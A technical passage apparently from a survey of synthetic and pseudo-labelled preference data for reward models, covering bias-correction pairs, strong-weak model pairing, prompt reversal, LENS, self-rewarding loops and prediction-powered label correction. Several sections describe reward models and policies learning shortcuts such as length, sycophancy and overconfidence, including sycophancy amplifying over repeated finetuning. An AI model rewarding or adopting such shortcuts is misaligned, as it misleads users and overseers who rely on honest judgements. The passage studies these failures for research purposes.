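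The training data suggest a cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators preferred that response 54.4% of the time. Jargon probably came with expertise in those answers, so the data never showed that people dislike the jargon itself.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Each new pair ranked the original preferred response above the biased rewrite. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. The table shows how the rate of disagreement with people changed.

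| Feature | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than the sampling error. The human judgements of vagueness came from three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. A single reward model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness improved by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively.

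Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before training, the reward models favoured structured answers about as much as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less. In the new pairs, the losing answer always has the feature, so training on them can only lower the feature's weight. A team should therefore measure a bias before training against it.

These training pairs also differ by more than a minimal edit, because the rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o rewrote it. This makes the label more likely to be correct, but it makes what the reward model learns from the pair less specific. Since GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, a reward model could also learn to penalise GPT-4o's style. Finally, training a reward model to ignore a wrong feature does not teach it the right one. A reward model for honesty that no longer favours long answers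 still needs other data to learn honesty.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

A team can get a pair without editing anything by giving the same prompt to a large model and a small one and labelling the large model's answer as preferred. The large model's answer is better only on average. When Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, a GPT-4o judge agreed with the label 80.5% of the time.

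Training the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with DPO raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 57.5.

Geng and colleagues explain how weak answers can improve a stronger model by analysing a simple classifier, the *student*, which learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With enough features and a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

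$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

$s$ measures how much moving away from the worse teacher and towards the better one would worsen the student's existing errors. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, $s$ is close to zero, and any gap between the teachers is useful. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, the left side is 0.096. The condition then fails if the better teacher's errors have a correlation above about 0.25 with the student's and the worse teacher's have none. Errors that both teachers share with the student largely cancel out.

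The assumption that the larger model is better is doubtful for a scarce objective. The larger model usually knows more, but it may also bluff more convincingly or flatter the user more. If it is less honest than the small model, $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ is negative and training pushes the policy towards less honesty, a mistake that can't be detected from the data.

Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the average quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one left the trained policy worse than it started. DPO had lowered the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect this is harmful when both are much better than what the policy can write.

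Reward models gain far less from these pairs. In Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, the fixed pairing that did best with DPO used Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, though much of its lead came from a single test of general response quality. A reward model trained on those pairs gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, little more than a third of the gain from random pairs. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. Because the same two models write every pair, a reward model can fit the data by recognising the small model's style, which doesn't help it rank two competent answers.

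The policy results were also fragile, falling sharply when IPO or SimPO replaced DPO. Geng and colleagues got good results with SimPO on their own pairs, so the weakness may depend on how the responses are paired. Developers have nevertheless used the method to train two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

### Writing a prompt that reverses the order

Length and style can act as shortcuts because they favour the same response whatever the prompt. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* by keeping both responses and changing the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. This answer loses to a corrected version under the original prompt, but wins under a new prompt that asks for three.

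If a reward model ignores the prompt and scores the corrected response $g$ higher than the other, its total loss on the two pairs is $-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)$. This is smallest at $g=0$, so no feature of the responses alone can reduce the loss. The reward model has to learn how the response relates to the prompt.

The method starts from prompts with requirements that a program can check:

1. Sample responses and keep those that meet some of the requirements but not all.
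2. Have a stronger model, the teacher, write a hint, and let the original model correct its own response. If the correction meets every requirement, it beats the failed response under the original prompt.
3. Ask the teacher what the failed response did achieve, and have it write a natural prompt asking for that.
4. Keep the reversed pair only if a separate check by a teacher model finds the failed response truthful, complete and clearly better under the new prompt.

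From 2,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues obtained 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with DPO on different mixtures and tested its implicit reward on 146 new pairs of responses, each under both prompts.

| Training data | Correct under original prompt | Correct under new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, 282 of them repeated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
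| Ordinary pairs plus 282 with mechanically altered requirements | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary pairs plus 282 reversed pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% |

Before training, the implicit reward of every response is zero, so ordinary pairs alone taught the policy to reject these responses even where they were right. The reversed pairs undid much of this, but the average lead under the new prompts was only 0.011, close to no preference. The imbalance in the data may be one reason, since a reward that ignored the prompt could still get 1,443 of the 1,725 training pairs (84%) right.

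Adding more reversed pairs may not help. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of reversed pairs from about 20% to 30% of the number of ordinary pairs, the average score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 35.5 to 32.8, below the 34.4 reached with no reversed pairs.

The order of each pair depends on the teacher's judgment as well as on how the pair is constructed. In a blind audit of 200 held-out pairs, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the reversed label 99% of the time. This accuracy came from strict selection, since only 282 of 2,428 near misses produced a reversed pair. Wang and colleagues exclude factual errors, unsafe content and incomplete answers, because no reasonable prompt makes them right. The method therefore suits qualities that depend on what the user asked for, and is little help in teaching a model not to state falsehoods. Wang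 and colleagues tested it only with DPO, so its value for a separate reward model is unknown.

This method only partly suits the objective of admitting uncertainty. If the prompt includes this year's census figure for the village, the confident answer is better. Adding that pair would stop the reward model from favouring the longer answer in every case. The model could still learn to favour longer answers whenever the prompt lacks the figure, so the team would also need to match the answers' lengths.

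### Perturbing embeddings

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that creates new pairs as *embeddings* rather than text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response inside a language model. LENS turns a small set of labelled pairs into several times as many pairs of embeddings for training a small reward model.

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a probability distribution over a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from a sample of that distribution. LENS compresses embeddings from 4,096 numbers to 16. An extra training term pushes preferred and rejected responses apart in the compressed space. LENS then adds a little random noise to each compressed response, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to full size. Each new embedding gets the label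 of the response it came from.

The order survives if the original gap in reward is large enough. For an ideal reward function $r^*$, Tao and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\epsilon)$$

where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the original embeddings, $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ the new ones, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d=16$ and $\epsilon$ is the VAE's error in rebuilding its input. They checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs. The average gap shrank from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order. By the formula, close pairs are the most likely to flip.

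A second theorem concerns when the extra pairs help, but its condition is reversed. By the paper's own estimates, the theoretical upper limit on the reward model's error is about $15.4/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ original pairs alone. With unlimited synthetic pairs added, the limit is about $5.63/N^{0.26}$, which comes from the VAE's imperfections. The first limit falls faster as $N$ grows, so adding synthetic pairs gives a lower limit only *below* 66 original pairs, whereas Tao and colleagues conclude that synthesis helps above 66. At 1,000 pairs, the limits are 0.49 without synthesis and 0.93 with it. These upper limits don't rule out gains in practice, but the theorem cannot explain them.

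Tao and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 16 responses and scoring its choices with a stronger Skywork reward model. Using LENS to expand a set of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs eightfold raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating and labelling new text instead, then fine-tuning a full reward model, gave an average score of 1.93, even though the labels came from a reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs. Generating the data took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 hours with text. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without a VAE, gave almost no improvement (1.46).

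With only 100 original pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. That is a useful gain, but 1,000 original pairs without expansion scored much higher. The score also depends on the amount of noise. On the 1,000 pairs, a noise variance of 0.01 gave 1.96, while 0.001 gave 1.63 and 1.0 gave 1.51. A team with 100 labels has few to spare for tuning the variance.

LENS cannot add information that the original labels lack. If 50 of 1,000 honesty pairs are conflict pairs, an eightfold expansion gives about 400 in 8,000, all clustered around the same 50. A weakly represented quality could also be lost when the VAE reduces 4,096 numbers to 16. The experiments used general preferences and summaries, so they did not test this.

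### Isolating the objective and varying the prompts

Constructed pairs work best when a team can change how well a reply meets the objective without changing anything else. A program can count bullet points, and a person can quickly see whether a caveat is present. Tact is harder, because almost any rewrite that makes a reply more tactful also changes its length, tone and content. Before generating thousands of pairs, a team could show annotators a few dozen and ask what differs between the replies besides the objective.

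When the objective can be isolated, the team can also build conflict pairs, which are scarce in ordinary data. For example, it could delete the caveat about the village's population and add a useful fact, such as where to find the latest census. The rejected answer is then less candid but more helpful, and a reward model that relies on helpfulness gets the pair wrong.

This control reduces diversity, because one editing instruction applied to similar prompts produces near-copies. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) diversify the prompts. They took 724 subjects from China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes and had GPT-4 list types of question for each subject, then write prompts of each type. Further steps repaired prompts with missing context and revised those that no model could carry out. This process produced 27,715 prompts. A judge supplied the labels, so only the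 prompt generation is relevant here.

With GPT-4o as the evaluator, DPO on Jin and colleagues' data beat DPO on two existing Chinese preference datasets for all ten starting models. But their dataset had about 262,000 pairs, while the other two had 17,000 and 11,000, so the gain may come from size as much as variety. Their supervised training is better evidence that size isn't the only factor, because all five base models did better when trained on 19,840 of their examples than on 3.6 million from an older dataset. However, GPT-4 had written the answers in the smaller set, which probably helped as well.

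A list of subjects varies the topic of the pairs but not the edit that separates the two answers. If every edit deletes a caveat, the reward model would learn only that caveats are good, even with answers about chemistry, law and music. When the objective is admitting uncertainty, the list should also cover the reasons an answer might be uncertain, such as outdated figures, disputed evidence or a question that leaves out a necessary detail, and it should include questions where no caveat belongs.

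## Reward models that label their own training data

A reward model that has learned something from a small set of labels can label more pairs itself and train on the results. These *pseudo-labels* cost almost nothing and, unlike labels from a separate judge, need no written criterion. A team with 300 honesty labels and thousands of unlabelled responses could enlarge its training set many times over this way, but the new labels may repeat the model's mistakes.

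### The basic loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs (the *seed* data).
2. Have it predict the better response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the predictions with a confidence of at least 80% and treat them as labels.
4. Train on these together with the seed data, then return to step 2.

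Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what people prefer. They can still help, because unlabelled responses show which features occur together. Suppose honest answers in the seed data tend to name their sources. If unlabelled answers that name sources also tend to admit gaps in the evidence, the model can learn to reward such admissions too. If the model has learned a shortcut from the seed data, it can likewise learn to reward features that occur with that shortcut.

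He et al. trained Llama 3 8B on about 44,000 labelled pairs, and it scored 68.8 on RewardBench. Three rounds of pseudo-labelling raised the score to 84.2, close to the 86.2 that the model reached when trained on the full set of real labels, which was 16 times as large.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) changes the rule for selecting self-labelled pairs as training proceeds. The reward model gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Early rounds keep pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. A later round keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both responses are good or both are bad. Starting from 15% of the labels in each dataset, the method raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average. On HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B improved from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% using all the labels.

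That starting point is suspiciously low. The paper's data split implies that the seed model was trained on roughly 11,500 labels, yet Galatolo and Beloucif's simple classifier reached 57.7% on HH-RLHF with 500 labels and a much smaller model. The seed model may have been undertrained, in which case some of the gain came from extra training rather than from the pseudo-labels. Both studies also started with far more labels than a team working on an under-represented objective would have.

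### Models that judge their own responses

The best-known version of the loop uses one model as both the reward model and the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response out of 5 three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process.

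| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data only | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 |

The model's writing improved, and its judging apparently improved slightly. The judging test used only 541 rated responses, so the 3-point gain could be partly chance. The model's responses also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments. They did not study safety or try more rounds of training.

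Later work found that the gains run out quickly. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) replaced the written scores with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. Its win rate, corrected for length, fell in the third round, as did that of a version in which the model was prompted to judge its own responses. Meta-Rewarding, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adds a third role in which the model grades its own judgments, so that its judging keeps improving along with its writing. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. Some recent systems use no labels and reward a model for being confident in its answers, according to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026). Confidence may be a useful signal in mathematics, where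 a model's most common answer is often right, but when the objective is honesty, rewarding confidence could encourage the wrong behaviour.

### A small evaluator that labels the rest

In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the evaluator separate from the policy. They asked GPT to score about 1,700 responses written by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, then trained a second copy of the base model on 1,500 of those scores. This evaluator labelled about 15,000 pairs for DPO.

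The policy gained 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training it directly on the responses GPT had scored raised the scores by less than 0.1 points. But with only 400 queries, the MMLU score fell by 0.8 points. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was smaller with 4,800 queries than with 1,200, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

The choice of responses to score also mattered. An evaluator needs examples of both good and bad responses, which the policy's own output supplies. When Chen and colleagues instead had GPT score the 3,000 human-written answers in their seed data, most received high scores, and balancing the set left only 200.

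### Labelling single responses

The largest pools of unlabelled text contain one response per prompt, so there is no pair to label. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels a single response as a winner if its reward is above a threshold. The supporting theorem applies once the model separates winners from losers by a sufficient margin, which is doubtful when the objective has few labels.

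A threshold also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give the example of one pair scored 101 and 100 and another scored 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but no single threshold separates the responses in both. To fix this, they add a penalty like the one described earlier for ensembles. It keeps each pair's scores centred on zero, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

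They tested this on reward models for individual users, with 25 to 150 labelled pairs for each user in the training data and as few as 9 for each new user. In the four settings where they removed the penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users in the training data. With the penalty, pseudo-labels raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. These gains are small, and the models also benefited from features taken from Skywork-Reward-V2 and from sharing most of the reward model across users. The gain also depends on the source of the unlabelled responses. In a separate test with 20% of labels flipped, pseudo-labels raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the same language models had written the labelled and unlabelled responses, and by 0.7 points when different ones had.

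### How accuracy can rise while the reward gets worse

Suppose a team wants a reward for honesty and has 1,000 unlabelled pairs of responses. The longer response is more honest in 800 pairs, and the shorter one is more honest in the other 200. The seed model has partly learned to use length as a proxy for honesty, so it correctly labels 90% of the 800 pairs but only 30% of the 200.

Such shortcuts are realistic. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models.

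A second model, the *student*, now trains on the 1,000 pseudo-labels. The seed model chose the longer response in 720 of the agreeing pairs and 140 of the conflict pairs, so length predicts 86% of the pseudo-labels. Honesty predicts only 78%. If the exceptions follow no pattern that the student can detect, it does best by treating them as noise and learning the majority label in each group:

| Pairs | Number | Seed model correct | Student correct |
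|---|---|---|---|
| Length agrees with honesty | 800 | 720 (90%) | 800 (100%) |
| Length conflicts with honesty | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 800 (80%) |

The student has corrected 80 random errors but lost 60 correct answers, so overall accuracy rises by two points. However, the student now rewards length alone. Another round would change nothing, because length predicts every label the student produces.

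The outcome depends on whether the seed model is right on more than half of the conflict pairs. If it were right on 55% of them instead of 30%, honesty would predict 83% of the pseudo-labels and length 81%. The majority label would then be correct in both groups, and the student could reach 100%. Self-training amplifies whichever answer is already more common among pairs the student can't tell apart.

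In Yuan and colleagues' first round, agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4%, almost the same change as in this example. We can't tell from the overall figure whether their model learned a shortcut.

He and colleagues' results are more informative because they report categories separately. The researchers say that RewardBench's Chat category favours longer responses and its Chat Hard category favours simpler ones. For PairRM, a small existing reward model, three rounds of pseudo-labelling raised the average score from 58.0 to 70.1 but lowered Chat Hard from 53.3 to 43.0. For Gemma 2B, training on real labels had already lowered Chat Hard from 50.0 to 36.0, and it stayed there after pseudo-labelling.

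However, two models improved on categories where they started below 50%. Llama 3 8B rose from 40.8 to 59.2 on Chat Hard, and PairRM rose from 39.8 to 88.9 on safety. A category contains many kinds of pair, and a model may learn to judge some kinds from its confident, correct labels on others. He et al. think larger models are better able to do well on both chat categories at once.

### Testing the usual safeguards

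**Confidence thresholds** help only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the example, it could easily be most confident when it follows the shortcut. Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of the labels that favour the longer response and 30% of the rest. Of the 730 labels kept, 81% would be correct, up from 78%. But among the conflict pairs, where the objective is hardest to learn, only 18 of the 130 remaining labels would be correct, or 14%, down from 30%.

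Good calibration doesn't protect against shortcuts either, because a model that follows one can still be perfectly calibrated overall. He et al. found that their Gemma model's confidence matched its accuracy better after three rounds, but they measured this over all pairs together.

He et al. keep the human seed labels in every round. If the example had 100 seed labels, about 20 would be on conflict pairs. With the 60 correct pseudo-labels, that makes 80 correct labels, still fewer than the 140 wrong ones. Giving the human labels more weight could let the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, but the seed model trained on those human labels alone and got only 30% of new conflict pairs right. Reusing them can limit the decline, but probably can't make the student much better than the seed model.

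Collecting new human labels each round adds information, but the team needs many of them to outweigh the pseudo-labels. If both kinds of label have equal weight, the team would need more than 80 new labels on conflict pairs in the first round, which requires labelling about 400 random pairs. After that round, all 200 pseudo-labels on conflict pairs are wrong, and the team would need to label about 1,000 random pairs.

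It is more efficient to discard the old pseudo-labels, retrain the seed model with the new human labels, and start the loop only once the model is right on most conflict pairs. If the team suspects a particular shortcut, it can search for pairs on which that shortcut is likely to fail and label those first. The team can also use human labels to correct the pseudo-labels statistically ("Correcting machine labels with a small human sample").

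Stopping early makes sense when later rounds add little. Huang and colleagues' second round helped least, and for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback it lowered accuracy. In the example, though, all the harm occurs in the first round, and a team watching overall accuracy would see an improvement. Huang and colleagues' rule stops training when too few confident predictions remain, which would not help against a model that is becoming more confident in a shortcut. The team has to track the conflict pairs separately. In a test set of 100 random pairs, the model would go from judging about 6 of the 20 conflict pairs correctly to judging none correctly.

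### What the theory guarantees

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that self-training never lowers accuracy. They assume that the seed model is right more than half the time, both overall and on its confident predictions. The worked example meets both conditions and its overall accuracy rises, so the theorem does not rule out learning a shortcut. They also assert, rather than prove, the main step, that training on mostly correct labels improves the model. A model that is right 78% of the time could well get worse if it trained on labels that were right 60% of the time.

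Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified loop in which the reward for a response is the log of the probability that the model gives it. Their measure of a starting model is

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to prompt $x$. A model that always gives its top response a probability of 50% has $\kappa_0 = 2$, and one that gives it 1% has $\kappa_0 = 100$. With $n$ pairs, a single round can fail at a rate of at least the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, leaving out logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. Failure here means that the top response still has a probability of 50% or less.

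For $T$ rounds, they prove that the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability below $1-\delta$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Both must be above zero. The proof also assumes that the model class contains the exact solution to the training problem.

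The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. But their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. In effect, the starting model must already be fairly confident on every prompt, which is hard to achieve for long answers. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9, the whole response has a probability below one in a billion.

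The guarantee also covers the model's confidence, not its correctness, so a model that confidently preferred the dishonest answer to every prompt would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to an external preference.

Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model's initial biases grow when it trains repeatedly on its own output, if this training is treated as repeated Bayesian learning. They also observed a bias in response length grow in an experiment with DPO.

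### How often repeated training enlarges a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, measured how often such growth occurs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a cynical view of people, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its rating rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

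When the models learned by imitation, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents amplified a trait. With chat responses, superstitious optimism grew in a model first trained on 24 examples but faded in one first trained on 26. It did not grow in any of ten repeats of a run that had amplified it, which used the same starting model and new random seeds. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. When a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent, and some models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

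DPO gave a different result. Each round treated the previous model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When training continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed coherent. When every round restarted from the original model, traits grew in only one configuration, and stopped growing there after the second round.

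Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop starts each round from the previous round's weights, like the version in which traits grew, and its responses got longer each round. Using a separate labeller doesn't prevent this. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a reward model to rank the policy's responses over three rounds of DPO. Without a length penalty, responses reached about three times the length of GPT-4's, and the length-corrected win rate was 12%, far below the uncorrected rate.

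Roe and colleagues studied policies rather than reward models, and in their DPO experiments they always labelled the newer model's response as preferred, without using a judge. Their results suggest restarting from the original weights each round, as Xu and colleagues do in PerSPL. This stops drift from building up in the weights, but it doesn't correct the labels. In the honesty example, a student restarted from the original weights would still learn to reward length, because the pseudo-labels favour longer responses.

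## Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Suppose a language-model judge that favours confident answers has labelled 20,000 pairs for honesty, and people have labelled 200. More labels from the judge would repeat the same error, and studying them more closely would not reveal it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that ordinary machine comparisons contain no information about how much of a response's lead is quality and how much is bias. The team can get that information from a few trusted human labels.

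It is better to use the 200 human labels to measure how the judge errs, and then subtract the error. Adding them to the pool would achieve little, because they would supply only 1% of the loss.

### The correction in steps

Take a single number first: how often a hedged answer beats a confident one.

1. Average the judge's labels over all 20,000 pairs. Say the hedged answer wins 45% of the time.
2. Have the judge label the 200 human-labelled pairs too, and compare. Say people prefer the hedged answer in 61% of them and the judge in 46%, a difference of 15 points.
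3. Add the difference to the first average, which gives 60%.

If the 200 pairs are a random sample from the same pool, the judge's average on them has the same expected value as its average on the 20,000. The two averages therefore cancel in expectation, leaving only the human average, however biased the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the "difference estimator". Machine-learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference* (PPI).

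To train a reward model, a team applies the same steps to the loss instead of the label:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(x_j,f_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(x_i,z_i)-\ell(x_i,f_i)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt with its two responses, $f$ is the machine's label, $z$ is the human label, and $\ell$ is the Bradley–Terry or DPO loss. For any fixed model weights, the two terms that use machine labels cancel in expectation, leaving the expected loss on human labels.

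Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, rewrite a version of this loss in a way that makes its effect easier to see. Each pair with both labels gets the single target

$$f + \frac{n+N}{n}(z-f)$$

With 200 human and 20,000 machine labels, the fraction is 101. If the judge's label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target becomes 101 instead of 1. If they agree, the target doesn't change. Each disagreement therefore stands in for about a hundred unchecked errors, which lets a few human labels correct many machine labels but also makes the result noisy. When a target is above 1, the loss on that pair has no minimum, so a flexible model can keep lowering it by becoming more confident about that pair. Training therefore has to stop early or limit the scores.

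### What 200 human labels become worth

The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people. Suppose the true preference rate is near one half and the judge errs equally often in both directions. A single label then has a variance of 0.25. The difference between a human and a machine label is zero when they agree and ±1 when they don't, so its variance is $1-a$, where $a$ is the rate of agreement. The corrected estimate has variance

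$$\frac{0.25}{20{,}000}+\frac{1-a}{200}$$

Dividing 0.25 by this gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise on their own.

| Agreement | Worth with the plain correction | Worth with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 952 | 1,010 |
| 80% | 247 | 311 |
| 75% | 198 | 266 |
| 60% | 124 | 208 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |

At 95% agreement, the correction is equivalent to adding about 750 human labels. At 80%, which is respectable for a judge, it is equivalent to adding fewer than 50. Below about 75%, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Collecting more machine labels hardly helps because the second term dominates. Even with unlimited machine labels, the effective number of human labels at 95% agreement would rise only from 952 to 1,000.

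The plain correction also has the largest advantage over human labels alone when the preference rate is near one half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same for a related correction. If people prefer one kind of answer 95% of the time, a human label has a variance of only 0.0475, and the plain correction gains nothing from a judge that agrees with them 95% of the time.

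### Tuning the weight on the machine labels

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss at low agreement by multiplying both machine terms by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\bar z_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

The bars are averages over the $n$ human-labelled or $N$ machine-labelled pairs. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge. The most precise choice is

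$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, this is 0.89 at 95% agreement, 0.59 at 80% and zero at 50%. The values in the last column of the table use it and never fall below 200.

That column assumes the team knows the covariance, but the team has to estimate it from the same 200 labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for bell-curve data, tuning then beats human labels alone only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, or about 54% agreement in the balanced example. With 20 labels it is 0.24, or about 62%. Tuning with a useless judge increases the variance by roughly 0.5% with 200 labels and 5% with 20.

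If a team tunes the weight and computes the error bars on the same labels, the usual formula makes the bars narrower than those from human labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Teams can avoid this by tuning the weight on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

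### When the two sets contain different responses

If the human labels come from an older dataset whose responses another model wrote, the judge's errors on those pairs are a poor guide to its errors on the new ones. Suppose the judge overstates the win rate of confident answers by 20 points when the responses are long, and is accurate when they are short. If 10% of the human-labelled pairs are long but 50% of the machine-labelled pairs are, the team will measure a bias of 2 points, while the actual bias in the machine labels is 10 points.

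Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, multiply each term of the correction by a *density ratio*, which is how much likelier the pair is in the machine-labelled set:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2|x)}$$

The two policies are the models that wrote the responses in each set. In the example, long pairs get a weight of 5 and short ones 0.56, and the measured bias rises to the correct 10 points. The estimate is less precise, however, because 200 labels with such uneven weights carry about as much information as 72 with equal ones.

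Weighting is harder with real responses because they contain many tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the ratio for that response is about 17,000, and a handful of pairs would determine the whole correction. Clipping the weights keeps them manageable but reintroduces some bias. Weighting also can't help with long pairs if people have labelled none, so the theory assumes *overlap*, meaning that every kind of response in the large set has a reasonable chance of appearing in the small one.

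### Debiased DPO on text

Xia and colleagues applied the plain correction to DPO and called the result DDPO. They trained models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters to write positive film reviews, summaries and dialogue replies. For the main tests, they started from datasets with good labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the right labels on a random 20% of the pairs. In a fourth test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the human labellers and a 1.7-billion-parameter one was the judge. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs.

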